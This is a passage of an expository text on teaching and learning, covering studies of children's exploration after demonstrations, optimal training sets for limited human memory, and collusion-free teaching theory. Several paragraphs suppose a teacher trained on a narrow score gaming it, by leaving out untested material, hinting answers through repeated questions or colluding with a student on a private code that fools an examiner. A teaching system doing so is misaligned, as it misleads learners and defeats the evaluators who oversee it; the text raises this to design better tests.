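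A student who is wrong about Bob's knowledge or aims will be wrong about the box too, or at least too sure of it. In the museum example, suppose the friend knows the full hours with probability $q$ and otherwise has only heard about Saturday. An informed friend says "Sunday" whenever the museum is open then, and an uninformed one always says "Saturday". A student who hears "Saturday" should then assign {1} probability $1/(2-q)$. This is about 91% if $q = 0.9$ and 67% if $q = 0.5$. If $q = 0$, it is 50%, and the student has learned nothing about Sunday from the remark. A student who fully trusts the friend would be certain of {1} in every case.

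Truthful labels protected the post office student from a teacher with bad intentions, but they don't protect a trusting student in the rectangle game. Suppose the true rectangle covers 40% of the board, and the teacher marks two inside points whose tightest rectangle covers 2%. Both labels are correct, but a trusting student will draw the small rectangle and misclassify 38% of the board. The same trust that lets a student learn from two points instead of six also lets a teacher mislead the student with correct labels.

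Honest mistakes may also do more harm when the learner expects a helpful teacher. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked people to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". Teachers often gave a correct string and then a near miss, such as 12345 and then 1234. Ouyang and Frank then compared two computer learners that had to pick the right rule out of three. For some settings, the learner that expected a helpful teacher gave the right rule a probability of 0.8, against 0.25 for the learner that did not. But the teachers had mislabelled 6.6% of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank conjecture that such errors may be especially damaging to a learner who expects help.

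People do rate a teacher lower for omissions they can see. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults cartoons in which a man discovered some or all of a gadget's four functions and then showed a woman some or all of the ones he had found. Two functions were useful (giving the time and the weather) and two were trivial (a beep and a "hello"). Participants rated the man's teaching ability on a seven-point scale. They rated a man who demonstrated two functions lower if he knew all four than if he knew only those two, and leaving out the useful functions lowered his rating more than leaving out the trivial ones.

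Bass and colleagues explain these ratings by running the model backwards. They treat $\alpha$ as the teacher's quality and infer it from what he showed, given what he knew and how much each function was worth. With two fitted parameters, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the story. Participants did not fully allow for a teacher's ignorance without a reminder. When a teacher had shown the only function he knew, his average rating rose by 0.77 points after participants answered questions about what he knew and intended.

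These participants had watched the man explore the gadget, so they knew what he was leaving out. A student normally sees only the lesson, and so cannot tell whether the teacher showed everything there was, didn't know the rest, or didn't bother to show it.

### Adjusting to a real student

The model also assumes that teacher and student consider the same hypotheses and agree beforehand on how plausible each one is. A real teacher has to find out what the student already believes. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to include this and reports two online experiments with 312 adults in total. Teachers chose examples that suited the learner's background knowledge and changed them in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they knew. Teacher and student can therefore correct a mismatch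 together, which the rectangle game didn't allow.

*Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, 2024) reports robust differences between individuals in how they teach. Some spontaneously reason about what the learner believes and plan ahead, while others rely on rules of thumb that take less effort.

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid teachers partly by their students' results. Each of 18 villages likes necklaces that contain three particular motifs, which are sequences of two or three beads in two colours. A teacher sees the motifs and makes one ten-bead necklace that contains them all. A learner sees only the necklace, and has to name the motifs and make two new necklaces that the village would buy. The 151 teachers received three dollars for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to a dollar, depending on how well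 learners did with their examples.

Pedagogical sampling is more likely to produce necklaces that fit few wrong sets of motifs. For example, if the two colours are written as 0 and 1 and the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 fits 13 wrong sets, while 0001100011 fits 46, so the model gives the first a higher probability. The first also looks simpler. The model's choices were generally simpler than random valid necklaces, even though nothing in its equations favours simplicity.

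Human teachers made even simpler necklaces. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, they tended to make 0010010100, which lists the three motifs in order from left to right and then repeats 00. The model preferred 1000000101, which doesn't list the motifs one after another. The model fit the teachers' choices best when Ham and colleagues added a preference for this left-to-right order. Neither that preference nor a preference for simplicity explained the choices as well by itself.

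The 295 learners, who didn't know where any necklace came from, named the most motifs correctly after seeing the human teachers' necklaces, fewer after the model's, and the fewest after random ones. When they made their own necklaces, only the human examples gave a reliable advantage over random ones. The human teachers had apparently anticipated a reading habit that the model didn't account for.

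Even so, learners named only about one motif in three. A simulated learner that assumed the necklace was a random valid one did slightly better, averaging 1.17 correct motifs against the learners' 0.99, so one necklace may not carry enough information. The learners' own necklaces were on average 0.57 beads away from one that the village would accept, but copying helps more here than in naming the motifs. The teacher's necklace was itself acceptable, so a learner who copied it and changed a single bead could be at most one bead off.

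## The toy with four functions: teaching that reduces exploration

A student who trusts a teacher also learns from what the teacher leaves out. If a friend tells you only that a museum is open on Saturday, you may infer that it is closed on Sunday. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether young children reason this way about a toy, and whether this reasoning keeps them from discovering more by themselves.

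The toy was a set of coloured plastic pipes on a board, with four functions that a child couldn't guess by looking. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden inside one end of a blue tube lit up the other end. A small pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed. Eighty-five children aged four to six played with the toy one at a time in a science museum.

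In the taught group, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. The interrupted group saw and heard the same, but then she said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down. For the accidental group, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by mistake, and repeated the action in apparent surprise. The baseline group saw no demonstration. The experimenter then invited every child to figure out how the toy worked and let them play until they had finished.

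| | Taught (25) | Interrupted (20) | Accidental (20) | Baseline (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions found besides the squeak, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Kinds of action tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.15 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | not compared |
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |

The taught children differed significantly from the combined comparison groups on every measure. They also played for less time, which could explain some of the missed discoveries, but they had already tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute. The most revealing comparison is with the interrupted group, because those children had the same lesson plus a reason to think it was unfinished, but Bonawitz and colleagues didn't test the difference between these two groups separately. Their summary that taught children focused "almost exclusively" on the squeaker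 is too strong, since these children spent about a third of their play on other things.

### Why a sensible child would stop looking

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children were reasoning well. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so a child who trusts the teacher will assume the demonstration was complete.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that, besides the squeaker, the toy has three parts that might do something, and the child gives each a 20% chance. The chance that none of them works is then $0.8^3$, or about 51%, and an accidental squeak doesn't change it, since it is no evidence about parts that nobody has tried. Now suppose a teacher shows only the squeak, and the child thinks that a teacher who knew of other functions would leave them all out just one time in ten. The chance that nothing else works becomes

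$$\frac{0.512}{0.512+0.488\times 0.1}\approx 91\%$$

and the chance that any particular part works falls from 20% to under 4%. At those odds, pressing the music pad may not seem worth the trouble.

Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, point out that a child could take the squeak to be the toy's only function, the best way to play with it, or the only way allowed. Wording can suggest a rule. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes work by Clegg and Legare in which children copied pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". A child who merely thinks the other parts are off limits has no false belief about the toy, but will still leave the music pad alone.

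### Lessons meant for somebody else

If children reason about why the teacher chose a demonstration, it should matter whom the teacher chose it for. A child who watches a lesson for another child of the same age would probably have been taught the same thing. A lesson for an adult may leave out things that adults already know or don't care about. In their second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues showed 64 children the squeak in one of four ways. The experimenter taught the child directly, taught another child about two metres away, taught the child's parent at the same distance, or said to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak.

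| | Taught directly | Saw a child taught | Saw a parent taught | Saw her play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Kinds of action tried | 3.13 | 3.94 | 5.31 | 5.13 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 52% | 60% | 37% | 36% |

As predicted, the first two groups explored less than the last two. Total playing time didn't differ significantly this time, and the gap in discoveries appeared within the first minute, so shorter play can't fully explain it. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule out that the children watched an unfamiliar child more closely than their own parent, but they note that children in both groups were equally likely to learn the squeak.

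### A perfect score on the squeak

If a teacher's reward depends only on whether the student can make the toy squeak, a demonstration is well worth giving, even if it reduces exploration. Shneidman and colleagues used a soft toy with a hidden beeper, suited to two-year-olds. Only two of the 18 children who saw no demonstration found the beep, while 58 of the 59 who saw one could produce it.

The taught lesson and the interrupted lesson would both earn close to the full reward, even though the children in the first experiment found almost twice as many other functions after the interrupted one. A teacher trained on this reward would therefore have no reason to add the sentence about having to stop. If the penalty for time included the student's playing time, training would favour the taught lesson, because the children who received it stopped playing a minute sooner.

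Showing all four functions would avoid the problem, and Bonawitz and colleagues accept that a knowledgeable teacher with enough time would do so. They deliberately built a toy that could do more than the experimenter showed. But three extra demonstrations take time and add nothing to a score based on the squeak, so this teacher would leave them out too. A teacher also can't demonstrate functions it doesn't know about, and a child playing freely might find a use for the toy that its designers never thought of.

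### Later experiments

Shneidman and colleagues found the same restriction in American two-year-olds, who had little or no schooling. They then compared American children with Yucatec Mayan children, who learn mostly by watching adults at work and seldom receive explicit lessons. Both groups explored less after a lesson than after watching an adult use the toy, so the effect does not come from years of being taught. Experience may still shape it, since the restriction grew with age only among the Mayan children.

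The evidence from Hungary is more mixed, though it looks more like a weak replication than a failed one. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 preschoolers with a new toy and varied which of its four functions the adult showed. Taught children found an average of 0.72 other functions, the same as in the original study, while children whose demonstration was interrupted found 1.34. The planned comparison between the taught group and three others gave $p = 0.044$, which missed the stricter threshold that Zsoldos and Király had set because they were making two comparisons. But the taught children tried significantly fewer kinds of action than those three groups, and they found significantly fewer functions than children who had no demonstration.

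Zsoldos and Király also let some children find a function for themselves. The adult then took the toy away for a moment and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super." The children who heard the longer remark later spent 53% of their play on the function they had found, about as much as children who had seen a demonstration with a similar remark. Yet they found an average of 1.09 other functions, against 1.03 for those who heard only "Super". In the model's terms, the adult hadn't chosen which function came first, so the child could conclude nothing from the missing ones. However, the researchers replaced ten children who wouldn't or couldn't find a first function, so these two groups included only successful explorers.

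A surprising demonstration may keep children curious too. In an undergraduate thesis, *Flexible Minds in Context*, Sebree (2026) had 220 children aged three to seven watch an adult turn on a toy light, either by pressing its button or by waving a finger in the air. Children tried more kinds of action after the wave. They tried more still if the adult had said "I wonder how this toy works" instead of "This is how my toy works".

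### Can children spot an incomplete lesson?

Children who know that a teacher has left things out before can compensate by exploring more. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes experiments by Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and others in which six- and seven-year-olds first explored a toy until they knew everything it did. A puppet then taught another puppet about the toy, showing only a wind-up mechanism. Children rated this teacher much lower if they knew of three other functions than if the mechanism was the only one. In a second experiment, the teacher then showed one of a new toy's four functions. Children who had seen this teacher give an incomplete lesson explored the new toy much more thoroughly than those who had seen a complete one.

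In the invented example above, a child who raises their estimate of the chance of an omission from 10% to 60% would give each untried part a 15% chance of working, instead of less than 4%. But like the adults who rated the man with the gadget, the children in Gweon's experiments knew what the teacher had left out, because they had explored the first toy before the lesson.

Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, showed children videos of one teacher who demonstrated a toy's only function and another who demonstrated only one of a toy's four functions. After learning what each toy could do, the children rated both teachers from 0 to 20. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the incomplete teacher 8.3 on average and the complete one 15.3, regardless of which they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds marked down the incomplete teacher only if they had seen the complete one first. When the incomplete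 teacher came first, the five-year-olds gave the two teachers 15.9 and 15.0, not a significant difference.

Ages four and five made up most of the age range in the squeaker experiments. Children of that age can infer from a lesson that a toy has no functions beyond the one taught, yet see nothing wrong with a teacher who misled someone in this way. So rewarding the teacher partly based on the student's rating would not reliably make up for a test that covers only the squeak.

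### Asking instead of showing

A teacher can draw attention to a function by asking about it instead of demonstrating it. *Questioning supports effective transmission of knowledge and increased exploratory learning* (2018) reports an experiment with 180 children aged four to six. Direct instruction from a knowledgeable teacher passed on the information but reduced exploration, as before. A question from a knowledgeable teacher passed on the information and encouraged exploration, even if the child only overheard the teacher asking someone else. The same question from a person who didn't know the answer had neither benefit.

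The asker's knowledge matters, which suggests that children treat a teacher's question as a hint that there is something worth finding. Unlike a demonstration, a question doesn't imply that the teacher has shown everything. *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers* (Daubert, Yu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from toys to storybooks by replacing some of the instruction with questions.

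Questions can also give away answers. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions*, found that children revise an answer when someone who should know the right one asks again. The second question adds no facts about the problem, but the child can infer from it that the first answer was wrong. A teacher rewarded for correct final answers could exploit this by asking again only after mistakes, so asking questions doesn't guarantee that the student has worked anything out.

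### A test on which the loss would show

The smallest change would be to test the other functions too. Suppose one question in ten is about a function the teacher didn't show, and every child can reproduce the squeak. With the discovery rates from the first experiment, children given the taught lesson would average 92.4%, and those given the interrupted lesson 94.3%. If half the questions were about the other functions, the averages would be 62% and about 72%.

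The wording of those questions matters because an examiner who points to the blue tube and asks what it does is prompting the student to try it, which the taught children neglected to do on their own. The student needs time alone with the toy, without hints about where to look. Bonawitz and colleagues tested children this way, but only for a few minutes right after the lesson. A child who took the toy home might find the music pad within a week, and a delayed test would show whether the loss lasts.

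Once the test also counts the other three functions, a teacher that knows them may demonstrate them all. That is a good lesson about this toy, but the score no longer measures whether the student would look for anything else. To measure that, the examiner would have to include functions the teacher doesn't know about. Some of the toys should also have nothing left to find, and students should lose a few points for wasted attempts. Otherwise the teacher could raise its reward by telling every student that there is always another function.

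## Line lengths: training sets computed for human memory

The children who kept to the squeaker were reasoning about their teacher. A student learning to sort things into two groups may simply recall a few earlier examples similar to the new one and choose the group most of them belonged to. People recall only some of the examples they have seen, and not always the most useful ones. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, built this weakness into a model of the student. They then searched for the 20 examples that would leave the model with the fewest errors, and tested them on people.

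The examples were horizontal lines on a screen, each belonging to one of two categories, say "short" and "long". A line above the midpoint of the range was more likely to be "long", but two lines of the same length could have different labels. The test covered 60 lengths, spaced evenly over the range. The best strategy, even for a student who knew all the probabilities, was to call every line above the midpoint "long" and every other line "short", which would still be wrong 21.6% of the time.

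### A student that compares with what it remembers

On a scale where the shortest line is 0 and the longest is 1, the model student calls a line of length $x$ "long" with probability

$$P(\text{long}\mid x)=\frac{(b+S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}}{(b+S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}+(b+S_{\text{short}})^{\gamma}},\qquad S_{\text{long}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{long}}e^{-c\,|x-x_i|}$$

$S_{\text{long}}$ is the new line's total similarity to the "long" lines in the lesson, and $S_{\text{short}}$ is its total similarity to the "short" ones. The number $c$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and $b$ represents irrelevant memories that favour neither category.

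The exponent $\gamma$ represents the student's capacity. Patil and colleagues base this interpretation on a related model, in which the student recalls examples one at a time, favoring similar ones, and answers once one category is $\gamma$ examples ahead. With a small $\gamma$, the student answers after a few recollections, so chance can lead it to the wrong answer. With a very large $\gamma$, it collects so much evidence that even a slight difference in similarity decides the answer.

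Fitting the three numbers to Giguère and Love's earlier experiment with people gave $b=5.07$, $c=2.96$ and $\gamma=4.80$. A comparison student with almost unlimited memory was identical except that $\gamma$ was ten times larger.

The formula shows why a lesson at the boundary fails for the student with limited memory. Suppose the teacher shows ten short lines of length 0.435 and ten long ones of length 0.565, and the test includes a line of length 0.9. This line is obviously long, but it doesn't closely resemble anything in the lesson and is nearly as similar to one group as to the other. The sums including $b$ are 8.8 for "long" and 7.6 for "short". With this small lead, the student with unlimited memory answers correctly 99.9% of the time, while the limited one does so 67% of the time.

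| Position of the two groups | Limited student says "long" at 0.6 | Limited student says "long" at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.435 and 0.565 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.135 and 0.865 | 76% | 98% |
| 0 and 1 | 71% | 98% |

Moving the groups apart improves accuracy a lot on the clear cases without lowering it at 0.6. Moving them all the way to the ends of the range goes too far, because the lines in the middle then resemble neither group.

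### Twenty lines

Patil and colleagues searched for the 20 line lengths that would minimize the model's expected error on the 60 test lines. This is the general objective of loss plus effort, with effort fixed at 20 examples. To make the search manageable, they varied only the lengths and gave each training line the more likely label for its length. A line above the midpoint was therefore always labeled "long" in training, even though it would sometimes be "short" in the test.

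The best lesson for the student with limited memory puts ten almost identical lines near 0.13 and ten near 0.87. Many lessons tie for best for the student with unlimited memory, because only the closest line on each side of the midpoint matters, and these two need only be equally far from it. Patil and colleagues picked two of these lessons, one with its lines bunched near the boundary and one with them spaced evenly outwards. They also generated lessons in which both the lengths and the labels varied randomly.

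| Lesson | Predicted error, limited memory | Predicted error, nearly unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Evenly spaced outwards | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Cases near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Psychologists call training material *idealized* when it plays down the ambiguous cases. Giguère and Love had idealized their lessons by intuition, while Patil and colleagues arrived at the same kind of lesson by optimization. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that this was partly circular, because the search could consider only lessons with idealized labels. Patil and colleagues answered that the other half of idealization, the move away from the boundary, emerged by itself. The table supports them, since the predictions for the limited student differ by 15 points even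 though all three designed lessons have clean labels.

### What 600 people did

Patil and colleagues gave each of 600 online participants one of the four lessons. Each participant saw 20 lines one at a time in random order, pressed a key to assign each line to one of two categories, and was then told whether the answer was correct. Participants then categorized the 60 test lines without feedback.

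During the lesson, people shown clear cases far from the category boundary gave the more likely label 89.9% of the time, against 65.2% for those shown random examples. This gap is weak evidence of better learning, because the clear cases were easier to label and came with consistent feedback.

On the test, people who had seen clear cases or evenly spaced ones did significantly better than people who had seen random or near-boundary ones. They were also more consistent, meaning they less often put neighbouring lengths into opposite categories. When Patil and colleagues scored the answers against the true probabilities, people who had seen near-boundary cases did significantly worse than even those who had seen random ones.

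That last result is the best evidence for the limited-memory model, because for a learner with unlimited memory, no lesson is better than the near-boundary one. The lines differed only in length, so irrelevant features can't explain the failure, though they might for the robot's teachers. Poor eyesight is also an unlikely explanation, because 97% of participants could point to the longer of the two near-boundary lines when they saw them side by side. Comparing the lines during the lesson was harder because they appeared one at a time and at changing places on the screen, so participants had to rely on memory.

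The evidence that the search found the best lesson for people is weaker. The evenly spaced lesson, which the model ranked second, did not produce significantly different results from the lesson it ranked first, and the test statistics suggest that people did slightly better with the evenly spaced one. That lesson imitates one that Giguère and Love had designed by hand, so the search improved on random examples but not on a psychologist's rule of thumb.

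The improvement was also modest. In *Machine Teaching*, a talk that covers this experiment, Zhu (2015) reports average test accuracies of 72.5% with the computed lesson and 69.8% with a random one. The model had predicted a gap of almost nine points. Another NIPS reviewer called random examples "a pretty low bar". A third complaint was that the model does not account for the order of the lines, although a limited memory probably favours recent ones.

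### What the lesson leaves out

Students who took the winning lesson never saw a line from the middle of the range, or the same length with two different labels. They classified better, but they could not learn from the lesson that labels in the middle are uncertain, or that some lines just above the midpoint are "short".

The reward gives the teacher no reason to teach students how often each label is correct. If the correct label for a line is "long" 60% of the time, a student who has learned that rate and answers "long" six times in ten will be right 52% of the time, because the student's answers vary independently of the true labels. A student who wrongly believes that all such lines are long, and therefore always answers "long", will be right 60% of the time. A teacher rewarded for accuracy does better with the second student. It would do equally well with a student who knows the rate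 and always gives the likelier answer, but teaching the rate would take extra examples without increasing the reward.

All this follows from the design of the lesson and the scoring. The experiment did not measure whether people came away overconfident, because they gave one answer per line and never said how sure they were. They may well have felt unsure about lines of middling length. After the winning lesson, the limited model calls a line of length 0.55 "long" only 64% of the time. But its answers are split because it remembers no similar lines, which is different from having learned that such lines can be either short or long, and a record of answers alone can't distinguish the two.

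A calibration test could show whether people had learned how often lines of each length are long. After the lesson, the examiner would show each of the 60 lines, ask how many out of 100 lines of exactly that length are long, and compare the answers with the true rates. Somebody who says 95 when the true number is 60 is overconfident. Somebody who says 50 might know that the labels are mixed or might be guessing, so the examiner should also ask whether ten lines of that length would all have the same label. A guesser could say yes without knowing which label it would be. People taught with random examples should take the same test, because their 20 lines include only a few from the middle and may not teach the rates either.

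The teacher's reward could also depend on the replies. If the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for long, 0 for short), then for the 60% line, a student who says 60% gets an average penalty of 0.24, and one who says 100% gets 0.40. The teacher might then get a higher reward by showing ambiguous cases.

*Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training* (Hornsby and Love, 2014) applied the same idea to telling normal mammograms from tumorous ones. In practice, someone who reads a doubtful mammogram can order another scan, but only if they realize the first one is doubtful.

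### When typical cases are the worst lesson

Lines of similar length all look alike, so one clear case can stand for its whole category. Photographs of butterflies vary much more. Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, taught people to recognize handwritten Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals and leaves, with three teaching images per category and a test on new images. They compared five ways of choosing the teaching images:

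| Choice of images | Average test score |
|---|---|
| One typical image per category, repeated | 58% |
| A fixed sequence computed in advance | 64% |
| The image the student seems likeliest to get wrong | 66% |
| Random | 67% |
| Adapted to the student's answers | 73% |

Repeating a typical case is very similar to the lesson that worked best with lines, but here it came last. The students seemed to do well during the lesson because the same few images kept coming back, but they had learned those images rather than the categories. A teacher rewarded for correct answers during the lesson would have favoured this method.

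The fixed sequence also did worse than random selection. Johns and colleagues computed it assuming the student would get every image right, so it didn't change when the student made mistakes. The adaptive teacher used the same selection rule but updated its estimate of the student after every answer. At each step it chose the image that, if learned, would most reduce the student's expected errors on the images not yet shown. It did better than random selection overall, but not for the leaves. Each leaf category was a genus containing several species that look different, and students tended to focus on one of them.

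A fixed lesson can do better than this. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (2020) reports that Singla and colleagues chose images for a student who switches between possible rules after mistakes, and that the people they taught classified new images significantly more accurately.

*Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans* (Basu and Christensen, 2013) also found that examples near the boundary taught poorly. Students sorted drawings of mushrooms into safe and poisonous by a rule that combined several measurements, such as stem width and cap height. In a pilot with 13 people, training on the mushrooms closest to the boundary led to a test accuracy of 53.6%, barely above guessing, while training on random ones led to 71.7%. The students complained bitterly. In the main study, earlier examples stayed on the screen even during the test. If the pilot worked the same way, limited memory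 can't fully explain the poor result.

Basu and Christensen then tried a teacher that used each student's mistakes to estimate which kinds of mushroom the student had not yet mastered, and drew examples from those. Alone, this was no better than random choice, apparently because the teacher soon began to concentrate on the hardest cases. When they combined it with a gradual move from easy to hard and a coloured mark showing each example's difficulty, accuracy rose from 61% to 73%. Only 11 people took that version, but each also took a random lesson for comparison.

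### Showing people where to look

All these teachers could send only examples and labels. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier and also highlighted the parts of each picture that its decision depended on, much as a birdwatcher would point at a wing when teaching a friend. After a student guessed, the screen flashed between the picture and the highlighted version. The teacher chose pictures that should rule out wrong ideas about the category, and favoured typical ones with small, distinct highlights. About 40 people took each version of each lesson, which had 20 teaching images followed by 20 new ones without highlights.

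| Test accuracy | Random, label only | Random, highlights | Computed, label only | Computed, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans, three diagnoses | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

With random pictures, highlights helped for all three subjects, by more than 11 points for two of them. The test used new pictures without highlights, so students had evidently learned something about where to look, which a label can't convey directly. The butterfly results are too close together to show much.

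For the Chinese characters, students taught with the full method did slightly worse than students shown random pictures without highlights. Mac Aodha and colleagues attributed part of this to the fourth picture, an oddly written character of the same kind as the third. Nearly everyone got it wrong, and students later did worse on that character. Random lessons differ from student to student, so one bad picture affects only a few people, but everyone given the computed lesson saw the same bad picture.

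The teacher had judged similarity by the classifier's internal measurements. Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the teacher's map of similarity from those groupings, and judged by hand which highlights were clear. The new lesson raised accuracy to 65.4%, the best result for this subject. Because the researchers changed the map and the highlight ratings together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The new map without highlights, however, reached only 53.1%.

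### A teacher that sees different neighbours

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mismatch in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*. Teacher and student each have a grid of the same items, but some items have swapped places on the teacher's grid. The teacher knows every item's category. It picks the item closest to the centre of each category on its own grid and reveals that item's label. The student then has to label everything else. Each revealed item sits in the middle of its category if the grids match, but otherwise it may be in a corner, where its correct label misleads a student who assumes that neighbours share a category.

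In the experiment, computer teachers taught 480 people, some with blank squares and others with stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by features such as neck length. Students generally scored higher when the teacher's grid was more like their own. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column. For blank squares in columns, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.59 and not significant, with only six levels of similarity to compare. Several participants filled in the grid with tile-like patterns instead of extending each label to its neighbours, so the teacher had the wrong model of how they generalized as well as the wrong grid.

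Sucholutsky and colleagues also report that close alignment can make up for a teacher's mistakes. Students were about as accurate with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with one that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8. However, every participant received correct labels. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing the answer key and rescoring the same responses. Rescoring can't capture how a student given a wrong label might notice that it didn't fit and stop trusting the others.

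A teacher can avoid the mismatch by choosing examples on the student's grid instead of its own. In simulations this worked very well with one student, but accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, because students who see the items differently need different examples and the teacher could send only one set to the whole class.

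## Codes between teacher and student

So far, the student has learned from what each example shows. A teacher and a student could instead agree on a code. They number the possible concepts and the items, and let item 1 stand for concept 1, item 2 for concept 2, and so on. If there are at least as many items as concepts, the teacher can then teach any concept with a single example. The student scores 100%, but an outsider who reads the same lesson learns only one fact about one item.

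Theorists call this collusion. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* describes it as teacher and student agreeing in advance on an unnatural encoding, instead of using features that distinguish the concept from other concepts. Goldman and Kearns ruled this out by requiring a lesson to work for every student whose conclusions are consistent with the examples. But their rule also excludes cases where a friend says "You can go on Saturday" and expects the listener to conclude that the museum is closed on Sunday.

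Goldman and Mathias proposed a looser criterion in 1996, and most later models of teaching satisfy it. It requires that every label in the lesson be true, and that once the lesson has led the student to the right concept, further true examples do not change the student's answer.

### Two lunches

Suppose a café serves either apple, bread and cheese or apple, bread and dates for lunch. A friend who knows today's lunch may name one item. You have both agreed that "apple" means the lunch with cheese and "bread" means the lunch with dates.

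You hear "apple" from your friend and conclude that there is cheese. Then a waiter mentions that there is also bread, which is true of both lunches. Under the criterion you must still conclude that there is cheese, because the waiter has only added a true fact to the lesson "apple". But if your friend had said "bread" and the waiter had added "apple", you would know the same two facts and would have to conclude that there are dates. You can't do both, so this code fails the criterion.

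It does allow "apple" for the lunch with cheese and "dates" for the lunch with dates. When you hear "apple", you conclude there are no dates, because your friend would have mentioned them. This is the museum inference again, and no true fact about the cheese lunch can contradict it.

Two concepts *clash* if the lesson for each is also true of the other. The two lunches clash under the forbidden code, because "apple" and "bread" are true of both, but not under the permitted one, because "dates" is false of the cheese lunch. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles prove in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that a set of lessons can satisfy the Goldman–Mathias criterion exactly when no two concepts clash.

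Suppose first that no two concepts clash. Let the student look for a concept that fits all the examples it has received and whose lesson is among them. If two concepts $C$ and $C'$ both met these conditions, $T(C)$ would be true of $C'$ and $T(C')$ of $C$, which is a clash. So when the teacher sends $T(C)$, the student finds only $C$, and it still does after any further examples that are true of $C$.

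Suppose that $C$ and $C'$ clash, and the student receives both lessons together. The combined examples are true of both $C$ and $C'$, and they include both $T(C)$ and $T(C')$. The criterion therefore requires the student to answer both $C$ and $C'$, which is impossible.

### Conventions that pass

The *no-clash teaching dimension* is the number of examples that the hardest concept needs when the teacher uses the shortest lessons that avoid clashes. By the theorem, no method that satisfies the criterion needs fewer examples in the worst case.

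For the post office it is 1, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 2. If the surcharge starts at parcel 450, the teacher says only that parcel 450 pays, and the student sets the threshold at the lightest parcel it has been told pays. More true examples wouldn't change the student's answer, because every other paying parcel is heavier. The code would fail if the teacher always named the next parcel up instead, because the lessons for thresholds 450 and 451 would be "451 pays" and "452 pays", and both statements are true of both thresholds.

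A convention can avoid clashes even when nothing about the concepts favours it over its opposite. Suppose a mountain road is open for two consecutive seasons each year. If the seasons are numbered from spring, the possible pairs are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, which form a ring. The teacher names only the first season of the pair. "Spring" is true of both {1,2} and {4,1}, so its truth alone doesn't identify the pair. But the lesson for {4,1} is "winter", which is false of {1,2}, so the two don't clash. The same holds for every other pair of neighbours, and opposite pairs don't clash because they have no season in common.

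Naming the last season instead of the first would pass just as well. A student who expects the wrong convention does worse than one who has no convention at all:

| How the student reads "spring" when the teacher names the first season | Accuracy over the four seasons |
|---|---|
| As the first season | 100% |
| Literally, choosing at random between the two possibilities | 75% on average |
| As the last season | 50% |

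An examiner who tests only the original teacher and student sees a perfect score. To discover that the score depends on a convention the two share, the examiner has to give the same lesson to a student who wasn't trained with that teacher.

The strangest permitted codes concern items that have nothing to do with one another. Suppose any combination of parcels may carry a surcharge. A literal student then has to hear about every parcel, but a student who knows the following convention needs only one label for each pair of parcels, A and B:

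| True state | Lesson |
|---|---|
| Neither pays | "A doesn't pay" |
| Only A pays | "B doesn't pay" |
| Only B pays | "B pays" |
| Both pay | "A pays" |

Each label rules out two of the four states, and the teacher's choice of which parcel to mention shows which of the other two is correct. For all 999 parcels, 500 labels are enough, and *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* proves that fewer would not be. A literal student with the same 500 labels would have to guess the other 499 and would score about 75%. A student who knows the convention scores 100%, including on parcels the lesson gives no evidence about. So the criterion excludes codes that stop working when the student learns more, but it doesn't require the lesson to give reasons for the student's answers.

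### Students with a ranking

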